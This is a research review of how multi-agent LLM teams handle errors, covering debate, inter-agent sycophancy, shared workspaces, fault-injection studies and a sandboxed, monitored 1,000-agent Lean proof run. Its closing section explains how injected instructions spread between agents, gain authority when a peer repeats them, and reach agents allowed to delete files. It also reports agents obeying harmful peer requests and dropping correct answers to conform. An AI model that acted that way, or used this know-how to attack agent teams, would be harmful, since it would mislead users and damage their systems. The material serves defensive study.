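Hu and colleagues (2025) treat debate as a way for agents to infer the concept behind a question, and prove that it can beat the initial majority vote under certain conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this work alongside the martingale result. The two theorems reach opposite conclusions but are compatible, because they rest on different assumptions about what an agent learns from a message. Only experiments can show which assumption is closer to how real models behave.

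If neutrality is the problem, a designer could try to make agents keep correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested an idealised version in which agents kept the correct answer once they had given it. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8 to 82.9 percent. This needs an answer key, and on multiple-choice questions it also preserves lucky guesses, so it overstates what better debating could achieve. Two practical versions used the majority answer instead of the key. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30 percent of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither averaged more than 76.3 percent, just below the 76.9 percent from a plain vote.

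### How a correct minority disappears

Suppose the six agents in the water example debate the size of the leaks. A1 and A3 have read the utility's records and answer 18 percent. The other four answer 38 percent because they relied on a newspaper article that misprints the figure. A3 gives up its answer when at least four colleagues disagree with it, while A1 does so only when all five disagree.

| Stage | Agents at 18 percent | Agents at 38 percent | What happens next |
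|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | A1, A3 | A2, A4, A5, A6 | A3 reads four answers against its own and switches |
| After round 1 | A1 | A2 to A6 | A1 now reads five answers against its own and switches |
| After round 2 | None | All six | The team reports 38 percent unanimously |

A vote would have given 38 percent at every stage, so the debate didn't change the team's accuracy. But it removed the disagreement, which was the only sign of trouble. Someone who saw a split of four to two would have had a reason to open the records, and a judge could still have chosen 18. After round 2, no agent gave the correct figure and the team looked certain.

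If A1 had quoted the line from the records and the other four had checked it, the same debate would have ended with all six agents at 18 percent. A vote could not have done this, because only a minority started with the correct answer. Whether debate helps depends on how often agents change their answers because of evidence rather than because they are outnumbered.

### Measuring sycophancy between agents

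Yao and colleagues define inter-agent sycophancy more narrowly, as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned task. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to agree with another agent's wrong one. A sycophantic judge accepts an answer because it is confident or well phrased, without assessing it independently.

Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates in which the agents disagree and at least one is right, like the one about the leaks. It is the share of these debates that don't end with every agent giving the correct answer. The name is a little misleading, because the rate also counts disagreements that are never resolved. In a team of three, a final split of two to one for the right answer counts as a collapse, although a majority vote would get it right. When there is a judge, only the judge's decision counts.

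The debaters were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, working in teams of two or three for five rounds. The questions came from MMLU Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, and CommonsenseQA. Qwen was always the judge. The table gives accuracy, with the collapse rate in brackets, for some of the teams.

| Test and debaters | Best single debater | Peer debate | Debate with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
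| MMLU Pro, two Qwen | 66.5% | 66.6% (63%) | 71.1% (46%) |
| MMLU Pro, two Llama | 62.9% | 62.0% (62%) | 65.6% (37%) |
| MMLU Pro, three Qwen | 66.5% | 72.1% (32%) | 72.8% (36%) |
| MMLU Pro, two Qwen and one Llama | 66.5% | 73.0% (27%) | 74.2% (37%) |
| CommonsenseQA, two Qwen | 85.5% | 83.6% (82%) | 86.7% (41%) |
| CommonsenseQA, one Qwen and one Llama | 85.5% | 81.0% (80%) | 86.5% (36%) |
| CommonsenseQA, three Qwen | 85.5% | 85.6% (43%) | 86.1% (50%) |

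Peer debate scored below the single agent in seven of the fourteen combinations of team and test, while debate with a judge scored above it in all fourteen. The high collapse rates apply only to debates that began with a useful disagreement. In the two-agent debates on MMLU Pro, about one question in ten ended in collapse.

The judge's contribution is hard to assess. Two Llama agents debating under a Qwen judge scored 65.6 percent on MMLU Pro, slightly below the 66.5 percent that Qwen scored alone. The experiment also did not compare debate with a vote over independent answers, so the gain from two agents to three may come simply from making a majority possible.

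To find out whether the collapses were sycophantic, Yao and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-mini, to score how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Agents with high scores abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between echoing and wrong decisions was 0.64. Part of the link may come from the scoring method, because an agent that switches to a colleague's answer tends to look like it is echoing, whatever its reasons. Sycophancy was lowest in the first round and grew later, so they recommended stopping after two or three rounds.

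### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues then varied how agreeable the agents were by giving each one of eight instructions. A level 1 "troublemaker" is told to put accuracy first, even if it has to disagree. A level 8 "peacemaker" is told to please the other agents, even at the expense of the facts. The researchers tested every combination of levels in two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA.

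Pairs of agents instructed to act as peacemakers usually did badly. With Qwen agents, this pairing had the lowest accuracy of all combinations, 82.0 percent. The best combination scored 83.9 percent, and agents without special instructions scored 83.6 percent. That gain of a quarter of a point could easily be luck, because the best combination was picked from 45.

When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent, accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.1 percent, and two troublemakers did best. In a team of one Llama and two Qwen agents, the best mix was a peacemaker with troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two types in general, but their results support this only for some teams. The results better support a simpler rule of not making every agent agreeable. No choice of instructions brought the two-agent debates on CommonsenseQA up to the 85.5 percent that Qwen reached alone.

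Changing the judge's instructions made little difference. With three debaters, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed around 86 to 87 percent whether the judge was told to insist on correctness or to please the debaters. The judge had to pick one of the debaters' answers, so it had no choice to make when they all agreed.

### Ten copies reading irrelevant messages

Debate gives an agent a second chance to answer, a longer prompt, and other agents' reasoning all at once. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to separate these effects using teams of ten copies of a small model. The copies answered over three rounds and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read shortened reasoning from the other nine. In a second condition, it read the same amount of reasoning about unrelated problems. In a third, it revised its own answer without reading any other copy's reasoning.

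The questions were GSM-Hard, which puts unusually large numbers into school mathematics problems, and a set of difficult university-level questions from MMLU.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
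| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

In every row of the table, copies that revised alone and then voted did at least as well as copies that debated, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be chance. Without that comparison, debate would look successful, because it more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard compared with a single answer. Revising alone also used far less computing. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, it took 5,396 tokens per question, compared with 18,240 for debate.

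Reading relevant messages helped no more than reading irrelevant ones in five of the six rows. The irrelevant messages were coherent solutions to other problems, so a model may still pick up useful steps or a better format from them. The comparison shows that other agents' work on the actual question added little, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a longer prompt.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the losses to three mechanisms. In one, which they call sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the most common answer among the other agents. They report a rate of up to 85.5 percent, for Qwen on the MMLU questions, but this appears to count every agent that matches the majority, including those that held the majority answer from the start. Agreement was already 87 percent before the agents had read anything. In the condition with unrelated reasoning, the same measure is about 25 percent, the rate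 at which answers to unrelated four-option questions would match by chance.

The change in agreement is better evidence of conformity. After three rounds, an average of 90 percent of the Qwen agents gave the same answer to an MMLU question when they debated, compared with 82 percent when they revised alone. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the figures were 68 and 47 percent. Debate did not improve accuracy in either case.

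The second mechanism is contextual fragility, in which extra text disrupts reasoning that had been correct. The clearest example is Ministral. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents with the correct answer switched to a wrong one in the next round 70 percent of the time, and those with a wrong answer corrected it only 11 percent of the time. Agreement also fell, so the agents weren't simply following the majority. On the MMLU questions, Ministral agents lost correct answers only 15 percent of the time.

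The third is consensus collapse, in which some agent has the correct answer but the vote discards it. On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral agent was right at the end of 53.0 percent of debates, while the team was right in 20.7 percent. This gap, here 32.3 points, is often larger without debate, so it is a poor measure of the harm debate does. For Llama on the MMLU questions, it was 24.3 points after debate and 41.7 after revising alone, because agents that work independently give more varied answers and one of them is more likely to be right. The harm is clearer in how often at least one agent is right. For Llama on the same questions, this was 89 percent after revising alone, but only 69 percent after debate.

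Reducing the number of messages didn't improve accuracy, which was still 60.7 percent on the MMLU questions when each Qwen agent read messages from two colleagues instead of nine. Agreement was lower, though, and the cost fell by more than half. Small models may be especially poor debaters, and these agents had no roles and no judge. In an early test with Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, agreement was even higher, at 96.5 percent, so larger size alone doesn't seem to prevent convergence.

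### How much should an agent trust its own view?

Conformity could be useful if agents gave their colleagues the right amount of weight. Han and colleagues varied this weight directly in their teams of seven agents, which judged 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. Each agent gave a verdict y, equal to 1 if it judged the claim false and 0 if true, and a confidence p. A formula then combined its verdict with its neighbours':

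$$s_i = \frac{\alpha\,p_i y_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j y_j}{\alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\sum_j p_j}.$$

The new verdict is "false" if $s_i$ is at least 0.5. The constant α is the weight on the agent's own view. When α is 0.75, the agent's own verdict counts as much as those of three equally confident neighbours, so in a full mesh at least five of the six other agents must disagree to overturn it. When α is 0.5, four are enough, which makes the rule an ordinary majority vote.

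The researchers compared peer networks, which updated for up to ten rounds, with teams in which a hub collected everyone's verdict and decided in one step. These results are for GPT-4o.

| Weight on own view (α) | Star, hub decides | Ring, two neighbours | Full mesh, six neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
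| 1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Accuracy peaked at an α of 0.75 in all three, and usually with the other two models as well. This suggests that an agent should change its verdict only when most of the others disagree. But the standard errors run as high as 0.09, so the exact peak and the mesh's small lead over the star don't mean much. An α of 1 also doesn't isolate the agents, since they still read the other verdicts before restating their own. Because the formula sets the weight, the experiment can't show whether a model would give its own verdict this much weight if instructed to.

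A hub can also bias a team's decision toward agents that run on the hub's own model, even when other agents are more accurate. When half of the outer agents ran on the hub's model and half on another, the hub's decision matched the first half more often. A GPT-3.5 hub agreed with outer GPT-3.5 agents 81 percent of the time and with the more accurate GPT-4o agents 69 percent of the time. Han and colleagues suggest that the hub prefers reasoning like its own, but copies of one model would also agree more often without any such preference because they make the same judgements.

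### When no agent can answer alone

In the tests so far, every agent received the whole question, so voting could work without communication. Anthropic tested groups whose members each knew something the others didn't. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent had showed that the other was better.

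Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36 percent, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts favored the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence once they had it, but the groups failed to pool it. Some agents never mentioned their private facts, and others didn't press them once the group had formed a view.

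In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found the same pattern across 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups with divided information scored 30.1 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with complete information. A vote over first answers would not fix this, because most agents would start with a wrong answer that their partial information supports.

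Telling agents to be more open to a lone dissenter might help, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In a separate Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. Anthropic concludes that more scepticism would protect agents from the liar but would also make them dismiss an agent that alone has the decisive fact.

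This is an inference from two experiments, neither of which varied how sceptical the agents were. Mythos 5 did well in both, keeping its accuracy near 85 percent despite the lies, so some models can improve on both. An agent doesn't have to trust everyone equally. It can check whether a surprising claim conflicts with other reports or comes with verifiable evidence.

### What would a better debate look like?

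Defenders of debate can fairly object that most of these tests used a weak form of it, in which copies of one model exchanged unguided messages. They propose using different models, having each one answer privately before the discussion, and adding a judge with access to the evidence.

Mixing models is the most common proposal, and *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) calls for it in its subtitle. Results have been inconsistent. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, replacing one of three Qwen agents with Llama raised peer-debate accuracy by 0.9 points on MMLU Pro and 0.3 on CommonsenseQA. In a team of two, the same replacement lowered accuracy on both tests. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system in which different models debate before a weighted vote, scored 54.0 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 52.5 percent for a simple vote over independent answers. These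 scores are consistent with a 198-question test, on which the difference would be three questions.

Mixing models can also improve a vote, so even a large gain from mixing isn't necessarily a gain from debate. A fair test has to compare a mixed team's answers after debate with a vote on the same team's first answers.

Agents in Du and colleagues' method already give their first answers privately, but this didn't stop the agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams from converging later. The first answers are still worth recording. Ministral's results on GSM-Hard included 100 cases in which debate failed and revising alone succeeded, and in 56 of them most agents had been right in the first round. A team that stored its first answers could have recovered many of these by comparing the first vote with the last.

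The case for giving the judge evidence rests mostly on indirect results. Yao and colleagues' judge read the debaters' arguments but had no separate source to check them against. The agent in Anthropic's experiment that held all the facts, and was almost always right, comes closer to the proposed judge. If a judge can read everything, though, it may not need the debaters. Debate would be more useful when the evidence is too long for one agent to read and the debaters can point to the passages that matter. In the argument over the leaks, the judge would only have to check the line A1 cited in the utility's records, and the four votes for 38 percent would no longer matter.

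## What does a shared workspace do to errors?

In a debate, each agent keeps its own answer and reads the others'. A shared workspace, or blackboard, replaces these separate answers with one record. Lost information becomes easier to recover, because any agent can look up what another left out. But a shared workspace gives little protection against false information, because every agent that reads the record later sees the same false entry. The harm from a false entry depends largely on whether something other than the agents tests it before they build on it.

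### From speech recognition to language models

The design goes back to Hearsay-II, a program for understanding spoken sentences that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s. Different modules proposed syllables, words or phrases and posted their guesses on a shared board. The program could then use a likely phrase to help settle a doubtful word, or a clear word to rule out a phrase. Each guess carried a credibility rating and links to the guesses that supported it.

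The general architecture that Han and Zhang revived comes from papers by Barbara Hayes-Roth in 1985 and Penny Nii in 1986. It has a board, a set of modules called knowledge sources, and a control unit that selects which module runs next. The modules could be as different as a set of rules and a neural network. They didn't need information about one another, but each had to be able to read the notation on the board.

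Language models can write to the workspace in ordinary prose, so a new agent can join without learning a special format. But prose entries don't have to carry ratings or links, so an agent can post "the town loses 38 percent of its water" without saying where the figure came from or how sure it is.

### Read the board, choose who acts, write back

Han and Zhang's system, LbMAS, starts by inventing a few expert roles to suit the question. It adds five permanent agents: a planner, a critic that points out errors, a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions, a cleaner that deletes useless messages, and a decider. Each agent runs on one of two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5-72B, chosen at random. The system then repeats a cycle:

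1. The control unit, which is also a language model, reads the question, the board and a short description of each agent, and picks the agents that will act.
2. Each of these agents reads the whole board and writes its output back.
3. The next round begins, unless the decider judges that the board holds enough for an answer. The system stops after four rounds in any case.

When the conflict-resolver finds a contradiction, the agents involved can discuss it in a private part of the board before each posts a new message.

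In the published algorithm, the software adds each message to the board before the next agent runs, so only the first agent writes without seeing another agent's work. If A2 acts first and posts 38 percent, the other five agents read that figure before they give their own. In the debates about the town's leaks, all six agents wrote down an answer before reading anyone else's.

LbMAS averaged 81.68 percent over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Han and Zhang report that it beat single models reasoning step by step by 4.33 points, but that compares it with the average of the two models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen alone averaged 80.09 percent, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 76.4 percent to LbMAS's 72.8, probably because LbMAS also used Llama, which is weaker at mathematics. LbMAS scored 78.6 percent on MATH when every agent ran on Qwen, but only 58.4 percent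 when every agent ran on Llama, below the 62.2 percent that Llama scored alone.

Han and Zhang also compared how many tokens the systems used on the 500 MATH problems. Some rival systems have a fixed structure, and others use extra tokens to search for a good one first.

| System | Structure | Total tokens (millions) | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPersona | Fixed | 2.2 | 65.8% |
| LbMAS | Board with control unit | 4.7 | 72.6% |
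| ChatEval | Fixed | 5.5 | 70.2% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | Fixed | 8.3 | 60.4% |
| MaAS | Found by search | 13.0 | 70.8% |
| LbMAS without control unit | Board | 13.9 | 72.8% |
| AFlow | Found by search | 16.7 | 69.3% |

The board looks like good value compared with other teams. Qwen working alone scored higher than every system in the table, but the comparison leaves out its cost.

The control unit reduces token use but has little effect on accuracy. When Han and Zhang removed it and let the agents decide for themselves whether to respond, token use rose to between three and four and a half times its previous level on three tests, while accuracy changed by about half a point at most.

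### Why one record cuts both ways

An error is easier to correct when it is stored in a single shared record. In the water pipeline, A2's wrong figure ends up in A3's draft and A4's recommendation, and somebody has to track down each copy. On a board, A1 can replace the one entry. In LbMAS the correction reaches each agent the next time it acts, because the agents have no memories of their own and work from the current board.

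The correction doesn't update what other agents have already worked out from the error. If A3 has posted a loss of 3.8 million litres a day, that entry stays on the board after A1 changes 38 percent to 18 percent, and nothing marks it as based on the old figure. Links between entries, like those in Hearsay-II, would show which ones to recalculate.

Even a true entry can become false as agents restate it. Suppose A2 correctly posts that the northern district loses 38 percent of its water, and A4 shortens this to "38 percent lost to leaks." A later reader can't tell that the figure covers one district, or that only A2 looked it up. A database can preserve some of this information by storing an author and a source with each entry, and Git, a system that tracks changes to shared files, records who last changed each line. But the agent that last reworded an entry, here A4, may not be the one that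 made the original claim.

Han and Zhang tried a version in which the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of removing them. Accuracy fell on all three tests, by nine questions out of 1,140, one out of 198 and eight out of 500. These differences are small, and the experiment concerned clutter, not planted errors. Deleting entries also has risks, because a cleaner can be wrong about what is useless. If it removes A1's correct 18 percent because four other entries give 38, no agent has a private copy to restore.

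The critic and the conflict-resolver could catch the misread digit, but the conflict-resolver can do so only if two entries disagree. If only A2 has read the table of leaks, the board holds only one figure, so there is no contradiction to find. The reading order makes a second, independent figure less likely, because an agent that has just read "38 percent" may copy it without opening the table.

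### The 25-point advantage under memory faults

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that a shared message pool raised a team's robustness score by about 25 percentage points when information went missing. The score is the share of tasks a system solved without a fault that it still solved with one. They planted 15 kinds of fault in three existing systems by rewriting instructions, altering what agents wrote or rerouting messages.

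The 25-point gap is between two of these systems, MetaGPT and Camel. MetaGPT, whose agents publish their work to a common pool, kept more than 90 percent of its successes when the researchers removed essential information. Camel, in which two agents take turns talking, kept about 67 percent. Jia and colleagues explain that later agents in MetaGPT could retrieve the missing information from the pool.

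That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pool. MetaGPT wrote short programs, while Camel shopped on a simulated website. With GPT-5 and no faults, MetaGPT also solved far more of its tasks, 99 percent against Camel's 37.8 percent. Each baseline comes from a single trial, so Camel may have solved some tasks by luck and could fail them on a second attempt even without a fault. This would lower Camel's robustness score but barely affect MetaGPT's. A fair test would run MetaGPT with and without its pool on the same tasks.

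MetaGPT's scores under other faults are more informative, because the system and the tasks stay the same. Ranges in the table cover the results with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model.

| Fault planted in MetaGPT | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% |
| Essential information removed | Over 90% |
| A plan that agents can't carry out | 44–56% |
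| False facts inserted | 23–45% |
| Conflicting roles given to one agent | 24–32% |
| Contradictory or vague task instructions | At most 14% |
| Agents told to trust others blindly, then given errors | 0% |

As one would expect of a shared pool, MetaGPT handled missing information well and false information badly. An agent that notices a gap can fill it from another entry if somebody posted the fact, which the groups in Anthropic's information-pooling experiment often failed to do. A false entry leaves no gap for the agent to notice. When the researchers inserted false facts, GPT-5 kept about twice as many successes as DeepSeek-V3, which Jia and colleagues attribute to GPT-5 comparing what it received with the original task. The pool helped in this case only because it still contained the original task.

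Jia and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's good results to its pool and its bad results to its linear order of work. Since MetaGPT has both, we can't tell from its scores how much each contributes. Its score of zero under blind trust isn't evidence against pools in particular, because Camel also scored zero.

Ordinary software dropped the duplicated messages and sent each agent only the messages meant for its role, so no agent had to notice the error. Checks that depend on a model's judgement were less reliable. A third system, Table-Critic, has a judge that can send a faulty answer back for revision. When the researchers told the judge to trust every answer, the system kept 71 percent of its successes with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6 percent with GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the instruction more closely.

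### Forty-five agents on a forum

Anthropic tested a shared workspace on finding security flaws in software, a job that needs little agreement between agents. Each of 45 agents had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same prompt, the same set of 15 open-source projects and a forum to coordinate on. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

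With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the forum team found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The forum team found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, about three times the independent agents' 3.2.

The totals aren't directly comparable because the independent agents had to stay within the core directories of each project. The forum team could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Counting only the flaws inside them leaves roughly 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on this basis. This rate is still hard to interpret because it is calculated from all the forum team's tokens, including those spent searching elsewhere. The forum team also ran for much longer, but that alone wouldn't raise its rate, because it kept finding flaws at a roughly constant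 pace.

The freedom to choose where to look may itself be an advantage of coordination. Agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To find out how much the forum contributed, Anthropic would have to give independent agents the same freedom.

The independent agents found 21 flaws. The forum team found 12 of the same flaws and 254 others. Anthropic takes the small overlap as a sign that the two methods complement each other, but it includes more than half of the independent agents' findings, and they added only nine flaws that the forum team had missed.

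This experiment provides little evidence about how errors spread, because the agents didn't rely on one another's work. An agent that overlooked a flaw didn't cause errors in the others' searches, and a false report had to get past the reviewers and the arbiter. Anthropic also tried a task with real dependencies. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. The games were all bad, whether the prompt left the agents to organise themselves, gave them set roles or put a "CEO" in charge.

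The models differed in how they used the shared code. In teams of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but the typical agent worked almost entirely in its own files. Working in separate files avoids conflicts, but it probably also means that few agents read a file closely enough to catch its author's mistakes. Of the models tested, only Sonnet 5 merged a high proportion of its changes while also doing real work on shared files.

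Copies of one model can also collide in a shared workspace because they make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their code branches the same name.

### A thousand agents and a proof checker

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has far more dependencies, since each lemma rests on others. Anthropic's agents first formalized it in August 2026, writing it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Martin, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

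The Prove2Me platform solved this with a more structured workspace. It kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on, so agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. According to Anthropic, the platform also stored a plain-language description of every statement, which let agents find and reuse one another's results. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days and used about six billion output tokens.

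The November run replaced Prove2Me with general tools. One lead and 999 helpers received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones). They also received the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the August proof. The lead was to divide the work and the helpers were to expect assignments from it, but the agents had to organise everything else themselves. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a SQL database, which can process many simultaneous writes without corrupting the data. Each agent wrote its proofs on its own Git branch and submitted them to the main branch, where a grader checked them.

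The second team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. It had a newer model, many more agents and a head start from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't show that a plain database works better than Prove2Me.

Four safeguards surrounded the team:

- Each agent worked in a **sandbox**, a separate virtual machine with no internet access.
- A single **gateway** carried everything that entered or left the sandboxes, including calls to the model and requests to Git and the database.
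- A **classifier** checked every shell command and file edit before it ran.
- An **offline monitor** reviewed each of the team's actions.

The separate machines also solved a practical problem. Agents that share a machine can make one another fail without communicating, by using up its memory, disk space or processing power. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one machine, these resources ran out so often that it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs.

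Anthropic's gateway let any agent write anything in the database and any other agent read it, much as in a full mesh, but all the traffic passed through one place where the operators could record it or cut it off. The gateway only relayed requests, so it couldn't misread a message and pass on its own version, as the hub agent in a star can.

None of the four safeguards was aimed at false mathematics. Suppose a helper writes in the database that a lemma holds when it doesn't. All the other agents can read the note, and using it doesn't look like an attack. They may waste hours on proofs that need the lemma, but Lean will reject those proofs because nobody can supply a valid proof of the lemma. However, Lean lets authors assume a statement without proof. The grader has to refuse submissions that do this, so that false claims in the team's notes don't get into its result.

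Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement. It doesn't check that the statement matches what its author meant. Anthropic reports in its longer account of the August run that the agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. The only Lean that humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A badly worded lemma may be impossible to prove or useless once proved, but it can't make the final theorem false. To protect the result, people therefore only had to get that line and the definitions behind it right, not millions of lines of proof.

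### Work without a proof checker

Few tasks have a test as strict as Lean's. Test suites for programs catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for. A reported security flaw can often be tested by attacking a copy of the program. But no automatic check would reject the figure of 38 percent in a report on a town's water supply.

The software that runs a shared workspace catches some conflicts, but only over who is editing what. In the C compiler project that Anthropic described, Git stopped two agents from claiming the same task and made them reconcile competing edits, which were frequent. But Git compares lines of text, not their meaning. If A2 writes 38 percent in one file and A1 writes 18 percent in another, both edits merge without a conflict. A database likewise stores a figure whether or not it is true.

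The remaining option is to have agents do the checking, which they can only do well if they look outside the workspace. An arbiter that reads only the board will find that the entries from A2, A3 and A4 are consistent with each other. To find the error, it has to open the utility's records, which is much easier if A2's entry names the table and row.

Part of this check can be automated, like Lean's. If two agents each read the table before seeing the other's figure on the board, ordinary software can compare their numbers without either agent having to suspect an error. But if both misread the digit in the same way, the numbers will match, and the board will show two separate readings of 38 percent, each citing the table.

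## How do injected instructions travel through a team?

Injected instructions travel along the same links as errors, but they can include a request to pass them on, and they gain authority when a trusted agent repeats them. In a comparison of five team structures, they reached their target most often in stars and trees, although the choice of model mattered at least as much as the structure.

### From a stranger's text to a colleague's request

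In the water example, a misread digit spreads only if later agents need the figure. The line planted in one of the utility's documents instructs AI systems to leave leaks out of the report and to copy the line itself, so it can spread even through agents whose work has nothing to do with leaks.

The line also looks more trustworthy as it moves. A2 reads it as a stranger's text in a document, but A3 finds it in A2's section, where it looks like a request from a teammate, which agents act on to get the team's work done. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested this step separately, and every model tested carried out a harmful command when another agent asked for it. According to *When Child Inherits* (2026), such requests have worked even on models that resisted the same instruction when it reached them directly.

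Researchers first showed self-spreading instructions in 2024. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes two early cases. Lee and Tiwari found that a compromised agent could copy a malicious prompt to the agents connected to it, and Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a demonstration worm that spread through email assistants. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds Agent Smith, in which Gu and colleagues used an image instead of text to carry the instructions. Lee and Tiwari proposed labelling text that agents write so that the next agent doesn't treat it as a trusted instruction.

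### Where the instruction enters

An attacker can usually reach only the agents that read outside text, such as web pages or emails, but the attacker's target is often a different agent, one with permission to delete files or send money. Suppose A2 is the only agent that reads outside documents and A6 is the only one that can publish the report. If each agent that receives a planted instruction passes it on 80 percent of the time, how often it reaches A6 depends on how the agents are connected.

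| Structure | Agents that must pass the line on | Chance that A6 reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | A2, A3, A4 and A5 | 41% |
| Star, A1 as hub | A2 and A1 | 64% |
| Blackboard | A2 | 80% |

The entry point matters as much as the structure. If A5 read outside documents in the pipeline, or A1 did in the star, the chance would also be 80 percent. On a blackboard, any writer that reads outside text is an equally effective entry point.

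*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) compared entry points for attacks on a six-agent team with an orchestrator. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 percent of the time, and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator succeeded 28 percent of the time. The orchestrator attacks did the most damage per success because they turned one compromised agent into a system-wide failure. Similarly, when Chataigner and colleagues planted sexist answers, one at the hub did more harm than four at the edge.

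Instructions don't always weaken as they pass from agent to agent. In *ValueFlow* (2026), only the planner in a writing team of a planner, a drafter and a reviser received an instruction to favour a value such as national security. The instruction's effect weakened by at most 0.11 points on a rating scale along the pipeline. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), by contrast, marked content survived almost completely in teams with direct links (96 to 100 percent with GPT-4.1 mini), but only 50 and 78 percent survived in two structures that forwarded it over several steps.

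The difference is probably that the planner's instruction shaped the plan, which the next agent works from, while a marker is extra text that an agent can drop when it summarises. Similarly, the omission of leaks could persist through every handoff in the water pipeline even if A3 dropped the line that demanded it.

### Five structures under attack

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, measured how often an instruction planted in outside text reaches an agent that has no outside contact. They built five topologies in three agent frameworks and ran them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each team's assigned task was to summarise a web page or explain a codebase. An attack succeeded if an agent with permission to change files and run commands carried out the planted instruction. Half of the instructions were harmful, such as deleting files, and half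 were harmless but irrelevant to the task. The table averages their published results over frameworks and models.

| Topology | Irrelevant instruction obeyed | Harmful instruction obeyed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% | 64% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% | 57% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% | 51% |

With about 1,800 runs per topology, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the star and the mesh, although the runs reused a small number of attack texts. Liang and colleagues suggest that hubs relay instructions with little loss. In a chain, more agents can reword or filter the instruction, and in a mesh it competes with other messages.

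The choice of model mattered slightly more than the topology. Average success ranged from 50 percent with GPT-4o to 66 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 16-point gap, compared with 13 points between the star and the mesh.

These rates are for attacks tailored to the team's wiring. Without tailoring, success rates mostly fell to 14–24 percent for irrelevant instructions and to 8 percent or less for harmful ones. But keeping the wiring secret is weak protection, because the researchers could work it out quite accurately from outside.

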